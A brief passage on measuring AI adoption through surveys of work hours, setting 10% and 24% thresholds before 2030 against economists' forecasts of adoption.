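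Surveys can measure AI adoption years before its effects appear in GDP. If AI assists more than 10% of work hours well before 2030, the economists' overall forecast of adoption was too low, and if the share passes 24%, adoption has exceeded even their forecast for rapid progress.
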